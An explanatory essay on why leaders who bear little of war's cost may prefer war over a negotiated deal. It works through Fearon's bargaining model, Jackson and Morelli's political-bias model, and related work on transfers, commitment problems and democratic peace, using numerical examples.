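# Leaders who bear little of war's cost, and the bias toward war this creates

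## Why wars happen when both sides would gain from a deal

The monarch, president or cabinet that orders a war rarely suffers most from it. Soldiers and their families, taxpayers, and civilians near the fighting bear most of the deaths and expense, while the leader may gain a great deal from victory, such as territory, a place in history or a firmer hold on office. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have long suspected that this mismatch leads countries into wars they would otherwise avoid. But the mismatch is not a complete explanation, because even a leader who cares nothing for the dead can often get more from a treaty than from a battle.

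The best-known statement of this argument is Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant expected citizens to hesitate if war required their consent, because they would have to fight, pay for the war from their own resources, repair the devastation and carry the debt afterwards. But a ruler who owns the state rather than belonging to it gives up none of his banquets, hunting or country houses, so he can resolve on war "as on a pleasure party". In a footnote, Kant tells of a Greek emperor who proposed to settle a quarrel with a Bulgarian prince by a duel. The prince answered that a smith who has tongs does not pluck glowing iron from the fire with his bare hands, meaning that he had soldiers to fight for him.

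Kant's remedy was a republican constitution, by which he meant representative government with the executive separate from the legislature. Nineteen years earlier, in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith had described a public on which that remedy might not work. In great empires, many people in the capital and in provinces far from the fighting feel hardly any inconvenience from a war. The government borrows, so taxes rise only a little, and in return these people enjoy "the amusement of reading in the newspapers the exploits of their own fleets". Peace usually disappoints them. Kant expected citizens to hesitate because they would bear the burdens of war, but the people Smith described bear very little of them, and giving them a vote on the war would not change that.

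### The bargaining model of war

Neither Kant nor Smith asked why a ruler with a strong army should need to use it. A weaker neighbour that expects to lose a province could hand it over, and both sides would save the cost of the campaign. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central puzzle. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in, so an explanation of the war has to show what stopped them from agreeing. It is not enough to show that one side expected to gain more than it lost, since some deal should have given it more still. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe this as now the standard view, one that has displaced the older account in widely used textbooks, in which states fight because they want what victory brings.

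The model itself is small. Two countries, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, say a stretch of territory that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs each side an amount c, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − c to A and 1 − p − c to B. A will therefore accept any share above p − c. B will accept any division that leaves it more than 1 − p − c, which means that A's share has to stay below p + c. Every split in between beats war for both:

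p − c < A's share < p + c

Suppose countries A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it (p = 0.5), and the war costs each of them 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each country, or 0.8 in total, because the fighting destroys the other 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both countries better off than a war would, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

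Making one side stronger moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning is 0.8, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. B gets a poor deal, but a better one than the 0.1 it could expect from fighting. The two sides' costs can also differ. In general, the range runs from p minus A's cost to p plus B's cost, so its width is the sum of the two costs. Anything that lowers both sides' costs therefore narrows the range. Lindsay (2024) applies this point to military AI in *The More Dismal Science*. Cost here is relative to the stakes, so the same number of deaths is a smaller c when the prize matters more.

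Fearon's argument requires three further assumptions, none of which he thinks is very demanding: there is a true probability that each side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently; neither side likes all-or-nothing gambles; and the prize can be divided.

### How bargaining breaks down

Given such a range, sensible leaders can still miss it. Fearon found two main reasons, and a third that he took less seriously.

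One reason is private information: a country knows things about its own strength, or its willingness to fight, that its opponent does not. The two can't fix this by telling each other, because each gains by exaggerating and so neither has much reason to believe the other. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, give an example that works with the costs used above. Country A is either strong, with a 3/4 chance of winning, or weak, with a 1/4 chance, and B thinks the two equally likely. A strong A will not settle for less than 0.65. If B offers that much, a weak A will pose as strong and take it too, leaving B with 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 B could expect from going to war. B does better still by offering slightly more than 0.15. A weak A accepts this offer and a strong A goes to war, so B averages about 0.5. B therefore makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of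 war, even though there is a deal both sides would prefer to war whether A is strong or weak.

If A is strong, it wants to prove it, and Jackson and Morelli see this as a reason for military parades and public nuclear tests. But sometimes proving strength reduces it. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. As Fearon points out, the Japanese could not explain how they meant to win without making it less likely that they would, and the Russians had no reason to believe mere boasting. A verbal warning was also unconvincing in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

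Countries can also fail to agree even when they know everything relevant about each other, because no authority can enforce a bargain between them. This commitment problem is most severe when power is shifting. Suppose the territory yields 1 every year, and each side values next year's yield at 90 per cent of this year's, so that holding all of it for ever is worth 10. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 70 per cent chance from next year. A war would cost B 1 in all. If B fights now, it can expect half of 10, less 1, which is 4. If it waits, the most A can offer is the whole of this year's yield, and from next year A will use its new strength to demand 0.8 a year, leaving B 0.2. B's total from waiting is worth 2.8 today, so B attacks. An even split for ever would have been worth 5 to each side, but a stronger A would have no reason to honour it.

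In this account, B fears the peace it will have to accept later rather than a future invasion. Fearon sees that fear in German worries about Russia's growing army before 1914, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself. A concession can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Jackson and Morelli's example is the Munich Agreement of 1938, after which Hitler invaded Czechoslovakia anyway. A big enough advantage from striking first also prevents a deal. If war costs each side 0.1, no peaceful split will hold when attacking first, rather than second, raises a country's chance of winning by more than 0.2.

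Fearon took less seriously the explanation that some prizes cannot be divided. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and a quarrel over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually add money or some other issue to the bargain. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Two countries could even draw lots, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to accept the result. For reasons of this kind, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war.

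### When the decider is not the country

All of these explanations treat a country as one person. The c in the model stands for A's cost, as though the same person bore the casualties, paid the taxes and decided whether to fight. Fearon acknowledges this and calls his states "billiard balls". At the start of his article, he lists three ways to explain why costly wars recur, including that leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. In a footnote, he grants that such mechanisms are "very important empirically" but sets them aside.

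Without that assumption, the same arithmetic applies, but the gains and costs that count are those of the decider, whoever settles whether the country fights. The decider may be a monarch, a junta, a cabinet or the voter in the middle, and an offer has to satisfy the decider to avert a war. In the even contest above, country A does well to accept anything over 0.4. A leader of A who feels few of the costs will hold out for more, which leaves B less room to find an acceptable offer. Fearon's result also requires fighting to be a cost, and he explicitly excepts states that enjoy it for its own sake. It is hard to think of a whole population that fits this exception, but Kant's ruler, who treats war as a pleasure party, fits it rather well.

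Economists would call this arrangement a principal-agent relation. A principal is someone who relies on another person, the agent, to act for them, as a client relies on a lawyer or shareholders on a manager. An agency problem arises when the agent wants something different and the principal cannot fully monitor or control the agent. Jackson and Morelli's survey adds this problem to Fearon's list, with the country as principal and its leader as agent. (It also adds conflicts among three or more parties, in which some coalition can always overturn the proposed deal.) Their earlier paper, *Political Bias and War* (2007), models the agency problem by comparing the leader's share of the gains from war with the leader's share of what is at risk.

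Moral hazard is the narrower idea that people take more risk when someone else bears the loss. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent parks less carefully. A leader whose citizens will absorb a defeat is in much the same position, although insurers agree to carry the risk and charge a premium for it, while few conscripts have been able to do either. The gap between leader and country can also bias leaders against war, because a politician who expects to lose office after a defeat may fear war more than the country has reason to.

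The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* lists unaccountable leaders first and uses Russia's invasion of Ukraine as its example. It argues that Putin, as a personalised autocrat, does not have to weigh the interests of soldiers and citizens. The essay also finds four other causes of the invasion, including uncertainty and unreliable promises, so the case illustrates how unaccountable leadership can lead to war but does not show how much of the invasion it explains. Lake and Wan describe a broader shift in research, with many scholars now examining the incentives of the particular people who chose wars that look irrational for the state.

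The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. Inspections and better intelligence can help where the obstacle is private information, and outside guarantors can help where it is commitment. Neither does much about a leader who knows the odds, could sign a binding treaty and would still rather fight. In Jackson and Morelli's model, such a leader can cause war even when both countries are fully informed and free to pay each other for an enforceable peace. They suggest in a note to the later survey that this case may also involve a failure of contract, but within the country, since citizens have no agreement with their leader that would make the leader's interests match their own.

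## Jackson and Morelli's model of leaders biased toward war

Jackson and Morelli designed their 2007 model to exclude Fearon's explanations for war. Both sides know the odds of winning, the stakes can be divided and, at first, treaties are binding. Any war in the model must therefore come from the leaders' own incentives.

In the model, a country with wealth w faces a rival with wealth v. War breaks out if either country's decider wants it. The first country wins with probability p, which may depend on how rich each side is. Fighting destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. For example, if each country has wealth 100, C is 0.1, and G is 0.4, then the winner ends up with 130 and the loser with 50.

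The decider owns a share of the country's wealth, called a, and would keep a share of any spoils, called a′. A king who owns a tenth of his country and would keep a fifth of any conquest has a = 0.1 and a′ = 0.2. Political bias is the ratio of the two:

B = a′ / a

The king's bias is therefore 2. His subjects own nine tenths of the country but would get only four fifths of the conquest, so war is a worse prospect for them than for the country as a whole.

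With probability p, the king receives his share of the spoils, a′Gv. He is certain to lose aCw to the destruction, and with probability 1 − p he also loses aGw to the victor. He wants war if

p × a′Gv > [C + (1 − p)G] × aw

Dividing both sides by a gives

B × pGv > [C + (1 − p)G] × w

The left-hand side is what the whole country expects to win, multiplied by the leader's bias, and the right-hand side is what the country expects to lose. If the two countries worth 100 have even odds, each expects to win 20 and lose 30. An unbiased leader would keep the peace, but a leader with a bias above 1.5 would want war.

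This condition depends only on the ratio of the two shares. A leader who would bear 1 per cent of the costs and take 2 per cent of the gains is as biased as one who would bear 30 per cent and take 60. A president who bears 1 per cent of the costs of a war and takes 1 per cent of the gains has a bias of 1, and decides as the country would if it were one person. So in this model, being insulated from the costs is not enough to make a leader warlike. Kant's ruler is dangerous because he keeps his banquets during the war and also gains a province from it.

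Jackson and Morelli write the shares as wealth, but they also mean them to cover power, personal recognition and favours to friendly companies. A general may gain from a war simply because it keeps the troops occupied. Fear of losing office after a defeat can lower a politician's bias below 1.

Costs and spoils also matter only through their ratio, so doubling both C and G changes nothing. Anything that lowers C alone, such as sending machines in place of soldiers, makes war attractive to less biased leaders.

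### When both leaders want war

Two unbiased leaders can never both want the same war. Whatever one country expects to take, the other expects to lose, so their combined expected loss is what the war destroys. One of them may still expect to gain. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning regardless of wealth, and that a country worth 100 faces a rival worth 200, with C and G as before. The poorer country expects to win 40 and lose 30, so even an unbiased leader would attack. The richer one expects to win 20 and lose 60.

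If each leader has some chance of winning, enough bias can make both want war, however high the ratio of destruction to spoils. In the even contest between countries worth 100, a bias above 1.5 on each side is enough. No payment can then keep the peace, because neither leader will pay to avoid a war he wants. Conversely, a high enough ratio of destruction to spoils would deter any two leaders, however biased. These results make up Jackson and Morelli's first proposition.

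### Paying for peace

A transfer can prevent a war only if one side wants to fight and the other does not. Jackson and Morelli count territory, control of the seas, trade concessions and royal marriages as transfers. Their examples include the partition of Poland in 1772 and the "land for peace" principle behind Israel's 1979 treaty with Egypt. They admit that direct evidence of transfers preventing wars is hard to find, since historians mostly study the wars that happened.

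If both leaders are unbiased and treaties bind, some transfer will always prevent war. In the coin-toss example, the poorer country expects to gain 10 from war and the richer one expects to lose 40. Any payment between 10 and 40 from the richer country to the poorer one leaves both better off than fighting. As in Fearon's model, the gap of 30 between these amounts is the wealth that war would destroy. Jackson and Morelli call this result "unbiased peace".

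A biased leader can close the gap. Return to the two countries worth 100, with even odds, C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, and let only one of the leaders be biased. The unbiased rival expects to win 20 and lose 30, so it will pay at most 10 for peace. The biased leader keeps the same share of a transfer as of the spoils. War is worth 20a′ − 30a to him and a transfer of t is worth a′t, so the least he will accept is

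t = 20 − 30/B

| Leader's bias | Least he will accept | Payments that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | None needed |
| 2 | 5 | 5 to 10 |
| 3 | 10 | Exactly 10 |
| 4 | 12.5 | None |

Above a bias of 3 there is no deal, even though war would leave the two countries 20 poorer between them. This is because the biased leader discounts the 30 in the formula, which is what his own country expects to lose, 10 through destruction and 20 through the risk of defeat. At a bias of 3, he treats this 30 as if it were 10. But the rival hopes to win the 20 that his country may lose in defeat, and counts it in full when deciding what peace is worth. This difference in how the two sides value the same wealth can outweigh everything that peace would save. If the leader discounted only the destruction and counted losses in defeat in full, those losses would cancel the expected spoils, and he would have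 no reason to start an even contest.

Even a very high bias rules out a deal only when the spoils are large compared with the destruction. As B rises, the leader's demand approaches 20, which is everything his country expects to win. If G were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the demand would approach only 10, and an unbiased rival would still be willing to pay that.

In Jackson and Morelli's second proposition, a transfer is more likely to prevent war if the target country's leader is less biased, the target is richer relative to the attacker, or the attacker is more likely to win. The target leader's bias matters because he also looks forward to plunder. If the rival's leader in the table had a bias of 1.25, he would pay at most 5, and there would be no deal with an attacker whose bias was above 2.

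More bias in the attacker can work either way. In the table, raising it from 1 to 2 creates a threat that a payment can remove, and raising it from 2 to 4 puts the price out of reach. Jackson and Morelli also suggest that a more biased attacker induces its target to offer more, but in their own formula the most that the target will pay does not depend on the attacker's bias. (They go on to show that citizens may gain from choosing a biased leader, who can extract larger transfers.)

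### When promises do not bind

Without an enforceable treaty, a transfer can prevent war only by removing the attacker's wish to fight. It helps by making the target less worth plundering and giving the attacker more to lose, but it may also make the attacker stronger.

As a result, a large payment can cause a war that a smaller one would have prevented. In Jackson and Morelli's example, both countries are worth 100, the odds are even, and C and G are both 0.1. The attacker's leader has a bias of 4 and the rival is unbiased. With a binding treaty, the rival could buy peace for 1.25, and it would be willing to pay up to 10. Suppose instead that there is no treaty, the rival pays the full 10, and the attacker's new advantage of 110 to 90 raises its chance of winning to three quarters. The attacker's leader then values the expected spoils at 27 and the expected losses at 17.5, so he attacks.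 If the rival pays only 8 and the odds stay close to even, he values the spoils at about 18.4 and the losses at about 19.8, so he keeps the peace. The example does not depend on these exact figures, though the jump in the odds between a payment of 8 and one of 10 may look contrived.

Even two unbiased countries can fight if they cannot make binding promises. Suppose a country with wealth of 1 faces a rival with wealth of 10, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country a tenth of its wealth (C = 0.1), and the winner takes a fifth of the loser's (G = 0.2). The rival will pay up to 1.9 to avoid war. But after receiving that much, the small country still expects to gain 0.81 from a war and lose 0.58, so it attacks. Under a binding treaty, a payment of 0.8 would have been enough to keep the peace.

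The same thing can happen if the richer side always wins. Say a country worth 25 threatens one worth 20, with C = 0.1 and G = 0.4. The poorer country will give up as much as 10 to avoid war, which would leave it with 10 and the richer country with 35. The richer country could then gain another 4 by fighting, at a cost of 3.5.

An exception arises when each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined wealth. Jackson and Morelli's fourth proposition is that two unbiased countries will then stay at peace without a treaty. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it involves no transfer. Beviá and Corchón (2009) point out in *Peace agreements without commitment* that an unbiased country never wants war on those terms. A country with a quarter of the combined wealth has one chance in four of plundering a rival three times as rich, and three chances in four of being plundered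 itself. Its expected gains and losses from plunder cancel, so on average it loses from war because of the destruction.

Beviá and Corchón also drop the assumption that a country's wealth translates directly into military strength. In their model, each side chooses how much to spend on the war. A poor country may commit everything it has while a rich one holds some back. This gives the poor country better odds than if strength simply matched wealth, and sometimes a reason to attack. A payment from rich to poor can then keep the peace without a treaty, unless the gap in wealth is very large.

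Rulers have often tried to pay for peace. In eleventh-century Spain, Christian kingdoms collected tribute from Muslim ones in return for peace. Two centuries earlier, Christian kingdoms had paid Muslim ones. Rome gave Alaric, the leader of the Visigoths, 5,000 pounds of gold and 30,000 pounds of silver to call off his siege in 409, but he sacked the city in 410.

### Weak countries that attack

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, was puzzled that a weak country will sometimes start a war, or refuse to give way, when it expects to lose. Rearranging the condition for wanting war shows how low a leader's chances can be:

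p > (1 + C/G) / (1 + B × v/w)

If two countries are equally rich, with C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, an unbiased leader attacks only if the chance of winning is above 62.5 per cent. A leader with a bias of 4 attacks if the chance is above 25 per cent. Jackson and Morelli use this difference to explain why democracies tend to win their wars against autocracies. If autocrats are more biased, they will enter more wars that they are likely to lose.

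But a weak attacker's leader may be unbiased. The formula multiplies B by v/w, the rival's wealth relative to the attacker's, so being poorer than the rival has the same effect as being biased. An unbiased leader whose rival is four times as rich will also attack if the chance of winning is above 25 per cent. The weak attackers in Beviá and Corchón's model are unbiased, but they have little to lose and a rich neighbour. Beviá and Corchón quote Adam Smith's remark that a wealthy nation is "of all nations the most likely to be attacked".

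The two explanations can also apply together. Jackson and Morelli suggest North Korea as a possible case, as a poor country with a biased leader and the prospect of suddenly improving its chances in a war. They argue that such a leader may be able to extract payments from other countries.

### Peace between democracies

Democracies have rarely fought each other, and political scientists disagree about why. One explanation, from Jackson and Morelli, is that unbiased leaders can avoid war. If elections and checks on power keep democratic leaders' bias close to 1, two democracies can always find a payment that both prefer to war, even if they share no values. A democracy facing a biased autocrat may be unable to find such a payment.

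The theory makes predictions based on leaders' bias, for which regime type is only a proxy. Two democracies could fight if their leaders were biased enough, and two autocrats whose fortunes followed those of their countries should be able to settle. The theory also requires treaties to be binding. Jackson and Morelli note that this may be difficult for democracies, which change leaders often, though a country's reputation may give a new leader reason to honour old agreements. The result covers only two countries at a time. If the richer side always wins, two of three equal and unbiased countries can gain by joining forces against the third.

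A better test would compare leaders who face different incentives under the same kind of regime. Term limits come close to providing this comparison, because a president who cannot run again has less to fear from voters. Pairs of democracies are usually less prone to conflict than pairs that include an autocracy, but Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, describe evidence that this difference disappears when at least one of the two democracies has binding term limits. In democracies with a two-term limit, conflict is also more likely in the leader's second term.

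A country's democratic values presumably don't weaken when its president is re-elected, so this favours explanations based on incentives over those based on shared norms. But it doesn't measure bias, and the prospect of an election doesn't always restrain a leader. In their later survey, Jackson and Morelli discuss work by the economists Hess and Orphanides, in which an incumbent who is likely to lose an election has more reason to start a war, because war is a chance to show ability.

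Comparisons across regimes fit the theory less neatly. Kellogg Insight's *Is Democracy Good for Peace* describes research by the economist Sandeep Baliga and colleagues, which found that pairs of limited democracies fought the most. Pairs of dictatorships were 36 per cent less likely to fight than these, and pairs of full democracies 95 per cent less likely. Jackson and Morelli would predict the low figure for full democracies, but if dictators were the most biased leaders, one would expect pairs of dictatorships to fight the most.

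Some autocrats may not be strongly biased toward war. Inkstick's *Checking in on Democratic Peace Part II* reports the view that similar regimes of any type tend not to fight each other, and that autocracies have their own checks and balances. An autocrat who answers to a party or an army might have a bias close to 1. This would reconcile the theory with the evidence, but unless researchers can measure bias separately from both regime type and the record of wars, they can explain almost any pattern by assuming that the leaders who fought were biased.

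Other explanations of peace between democracies do not need bias. Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, supposes that the citizens of a democracy will extend their own rights to the people of any territory they conquer. The citizens therefore can't live off the conquered population, so two democracies have little to gain from annexing each other. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, this explanation depends on G being small, whatever the value of B. A democracy may still attack an autocracy if absorbing it or changing its regime costs less than arming against it indefinitely.

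Fearon had earlier proposed that democratic leaders suffer more politically at home for backing down from a public threat, which makes their threats easier to believe and miscalculation less likely. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) reports evidence against this from a survey experiment in which 1,404 people in the United States judged threats made by a foreign country. They recognised that its leader would suffer politically for backing down, but saw no difference in this between a democratic leader and a dictator. Foreign ministries may judge threats differently from the public, but the result makes it harder to attribute the democratic peace to more believable threats.

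### What the model takes for granted

Jackson and Morelli show that victory reduces a ruler's bias, which the basic model treats as fixed. A ruler who owns 10 per cent of a country worth 100 and keeps 40 per cent of any spoils has a bias of 4. If he wins the even contest, his country is worth 130 and he owns 25 of that, or about 19 per cent. He now has more of his own wealth at risk, so his bias falls to about 2.1. His remaining rivals are also poor compared with his enlarged country, so he has less to gain from attacking them. Jackson and Morelli see this as a limit on the growth of empires, whose rulers may stop wanting war just as the empires become attractive targets for poorer neighbours.

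Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extend the model to a biased leader who stays in power for a long time. In their version, war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay, so a long peace is weak evidence that a leader is unbiased.

A more serious objection is to the assumption that one person decides for each country. Suppose a leader with a bias of 4 risks 1 per cent of his country's wealth and would take 4 per cent of the spoils. In the even contest, war brings him an expected gain of 0.5 and costs everyone else in his country 10.5. His fellow citizens could pay him 0.6 to keep the peace, and all of them would be better off. The rival could also pay him. It won't pay the 12.5 he would demand for his country, but it could easily afford 0.6 for him personally. The basic model excludes such payments. Jackson and Morelli accept that if everyone involved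 could make transfers and keep their promises, there would be no war.

Davis (2021), in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, argues from this that the political influence of those who gain from war matters less when a country can move money between citizens with little waste. In his model, one domestic group receives the proceeds of war and another the proceeds of peace, and the government can tax either to compensate the other. If transfers waste nothing, the government does best to choose whichever option is worth more in total and then divide the proceeds as it likes. Even if the pro-war group has a thousand times the influence of the other group, this affects only how the government divides the money.

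Influence affects the choice between war and peace only when some of the money is lost in the transfer. Taxes discourage work and cost money to collect, and voters might well object to compensating an arms manufacturer for a war that was avoided. Davis shows that war becomes more likely when it is costly to take money from those who gain from peace, and less likely when it is costly to take it from those who gain from war. Since most real transfers have some cost, his argument narrows Jackson and Morelli's result without overturning it. A biased leader is most dangerous where the people who would suffer from a war have no practical way to pay him to avoid it.

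Jackson and Morelli also assume that both sides know the odds of winning. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu 2021) combines private information with political bias, which affects how much of the cost of war a leader feels. A settlement is certain to prevent war only if it satisfies each side as if that side were as strong as it could be.

In the earlier case, a country may be strong or weak, with a 3/4 or a 1/4 chance of winning. If war costs each side 0.2, a settlement that rules out war must give this country at least 0.55, in case it is strong, and its rival at least 0.3, which is what the rival expects from fighting an opponent of unknown strength. These shares total 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to spare. But if the first country's leader decides alone and feels none of the cost of war, he will need 0.75 if his country is strong. The total is then 1.05, which is more than there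 is to divide, so no settlement can rule out war. If both sides knew the odds, there would still be a deal that he preferred to fighting.

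## When a leader's low costs shrink the room for a deal and when they remove it

A leader who feels none of the cost of war will still accept some deals, because ignoring the cost of fighting shrinks the room for a deal but does not by itself remove it. A leader with a high enough political bias may refuse every deal, because that leader ignores a different set of losses.

Return to countries A and B, which are dividing a prize worth 1. Give each decider a cost weight, λ, meaning the fraction of the country's war costs that the decider feels. A weight of 1 means all of them and 0 means none. (It can exceed 1, for instance for a president whom voters would throw out over the casualties.) Liu represents political bias in this way. With 1 standing for A and 2 for B, war is worth p − λ₁c₁ to A's leader and 1 − p − λ₂c₂ to B's. Both prefer a deal to war if

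p − λ₁c₁ < A's share < p + λ₂c₂

The width of this range is λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂, the total cost that the two leaders feel. In the earlier example, with even odds and a cost of 0.1 to each country, giving each leader a weight of 0.1 shrinks the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.49–0.51. The range is then a tenth as wide, but both leaders still prefer an even split to war.

Some deal remains possible however small the weights are. Krainin and Ramsay (2018), in *Dyadic Conflict*, state as a general result that a low share of the costs never causes war when both sides know each other's strength. If both weights are zero, the range of deals shrinks to a single split that matches each side's odds of winning, and the leaders like it exactly as much as war. Fearon points out that even then, leaders who dislike risk would strictly prefer some deals to war, because a treaty gives them for certain what war offers only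 as a gamble.

A narrow range makes a deal harder to reach, though. Suppose the only workable borders are a river, which would give A 0.45 of the territory, and a ridge, which would give it 0.55. Leaders who feel the full cost of war would both accept either border, but if they feel only a tenth of it, each border is unacceptable to one of them. If both leaders are too optimistic about winning, a deal remains possible with a combined overestimate of up to 20 percentage points in the first case and only 2 in the second. The first-strike advantage needed to rule out any stable split likewise falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

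The declining side's cost weight has less effect on wars to forestall a rising power. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning was about to rise by 20 points, and B attacked. The smallest rise that would make B attack is about 6.7 points if its leader feels the whole cost of war, and about 5.7 if the leader feels a tenth of it. The two figures are close because a leader who minds war less can also threaten it more credibly next year, and so can expect a better deal by waiting.

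### What a private benefit from war adds

Now suppose that A's leader gains something from the war itself that no peaceful deal would supply, such as glory or a tighter grip on the army. Call this private benefit b. War is then worth p − λ₁c₁ + b to him, which raises the least he will accept by b. The range disappears once

b > λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂

With both cost weights at 0.1, a private benefit of 0.03 is enough to rule out a deal, because A's leader now wants at least 0.52 of the prize and B's will concede at most 0.51. If both leaders felt the full cost of war, the same benefit would only raise the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.43. Low cost weights therefore let a small private benefit cause a war, even with full information. If the glory comes only with victory, the private benefit b is the value of that glory multiplied by the chance of winning, so at even odds the glory would need to be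 worth 6 per cent of the prize.

A leader will fight for the private benefit b only if conquering a province is worth more to him than being given it. Wanting the province very badly does not count as a private benefit, because he can receive it by treaty.

The extra gain can also be money. Krainin and Ramsay show how it could arise from a country's own tax system. Suppose A's ruling elite keeps half of whatever a treaty brings in but 80 per cent of whatever A wins in a war, because the rest of the population finds the spoils harder to tax. A has an even chance of winning, and the elite feels a cost of 0.05 from fighting. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.35 to the elite. Since the elite keeps only half of any settlement, it needs A to receive 0.7, but B will concede no more than 0.6. If the elite kept half of the gains from war as well, it would settle for 0.4.

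### Why Jackson and Morelli need no private benefit

In Jackson and Morelli's model, a leader with no taste for glory can still refuse every deal, because he discounts what his country would lose in a defeat as well as what the war would destroy. His bias can be restated as a cost weight and a private benefit. In the even contest between countries worth 100, a leader with a bias of 4 feels only 2.5 of the 10 lost to destruction, which is a cost weight of 0.25. He also ignores 15 of the 20 that his country expects to lose to plunder, which has the same effect on his choice as a private benefit of 15.

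Together the two leaders feel costs of 12.5, including the unbiased rival's 10. The equivalent private benefit of 15 exceeds that total, so there is no deal. At a bias of 3, the benefit and the total felt cost are both about 13.3, which is why 3 was the limit in that example.

It therefore matters which of war's losses a leader is sheltered from. A leader whose children are not in the army and whose money is abroad may feel little of the destruction, but he may still fear losing a province if his officers would depose him for it. Jackson and Morelli use a single share, a, for everything the leader has at risk, so in their model a leader sheltered from destruction is equally sheltered from losing territory. Where that is wrong, a leader's indifference to casualties is weaker evidence that he would turn down a reasonable offer.

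### When the other side's costs or strength are unknown

When the two sides have private information, low cost weights can raise the chance of war even if neither leader gets a private benefit from war. How much they raise it depends on what the two sides don't know. The two examples below are invented. Both use the bargaining procedure in one of Fearon's models, in which A makes a single final demand and B accepts it or fights. The leaders of A and B feel costs f₁ = λ₁c₁ and f₂ = λ₂c₂.

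In the first example, both sides know the odds, but A does not know how much B's leader minds war. His felt cost could be anything from 0 to K, with every value equally likely. If A demands p + k, B's leader fights whenever his felt cost is below k, which has a probability of k/K. A slightly higher demand brings A slightly more if B accepts, which has a probability of 1 − k/K. But it also tips a few more versions of B's leader into fighting, and each time that happens A loses k + f₁, the difference between its demand and the value of war. The gain and the loss balance when K − k = k + f₁, so A does best to set k at (K − f₁)/2. This gives

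chance of war = ½ × (1 − f₁/K)

If K is 0.2 and A's leader feels a cost of 0.1, the chance of war is 25 per cent. If A's leader feels a cost of only 0.01, he demands 0.595 instead of 0.55, and the chance rises to 47.5 per cent. But if the costs felt on both sides fall tenfold from their original levels, the chance is 25 per cent again, because A's leader, though he has less to fear from a war, also has less to gain by pressing an opponent who will concede very little.

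In the second example, A knows what war would cost B's leader but not how strong B is. A's chance of winning could lie anywhere in a band of width D, and only B knows where. B's leader accepts a demand of up to p + f₂. When A raises its demand a little, the version of B that switches from accepting to fighting is one that was only just willing to accept. Fighting it costs A exactly f₁ + f₂ compared with a deal. A goes on raising its demand until the chance that B accepts has fallen to (f₁ + f₂)/D, which gives

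chance of war = 1 − (f₁ + f₂)/D

If the felt costs add up to more than D, A makes a demand that every version of B accepts. In the table, D is 0.4, so A's chance of winning is between 30 and 70 per cent.

| Costs the leaders feel | Chance of war if B's costs are unknown | Chance of war if B's strength is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Both feel them in full | 25% | 50% |
| Only A's leader feels a tenth | 47.5% | 72.5% |
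| Only B's leader feels a tenth | 0% | 72.5% |
| Both feel a tenth | 25% | 95% |

The last row differs so much because sheltering B's leader also makes him more predictable in the first example. If his felt cost must lie between 0 and 0.02, A has little left to guess. But sheltering him doesn't reduce A's uncertainty about the strength of his army, and it shrinks the room for agreement that used to absorb that uncertainty.

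In the third row, A's leader still bears the full cost of war, but B's leader is sheltered. A's leader can gain at most 0.02 by demanding more than half, so he demands exactly half and B always accepts. This holds only if A's leader knows that B's leader is sheltered.

Real crises involve both kinds of uncertainty, though one may dominate. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, use Britain and Germany in the 1930s to illustrate uncertainty about resolve. The Foreign Office knew roughly how strong Germany was but not how far Hitler would go. Their example of uncertainty about strength is the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. After the 1967 war, few doubted that Israel would fight if attacked, but Egypt and Syria could not be sure how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

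In the table, a cost that a leader ignores also has the same effect as a cost that no longer exists. If robots replaced soldiers, the real cost of war to a country might fall. This would narrow the range as much as a lower cost weight would, but each war would also destroy less. When only the leaders' weights fall, the two countries in these examples still lose 0.2 in every war.

### What any negotiation could achieve

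The percentages depend on A making a single, final offer, but real diplomats can usually make another. Fey and Ramsay avoid this problem by using mechanism design to study what any procedure could achieve, including haggling, arbitration and mediation, as long as either side may walk away and fight. The method relies on a theorem that a simple negotiation, in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie, can produce any result that a more complicated one can.

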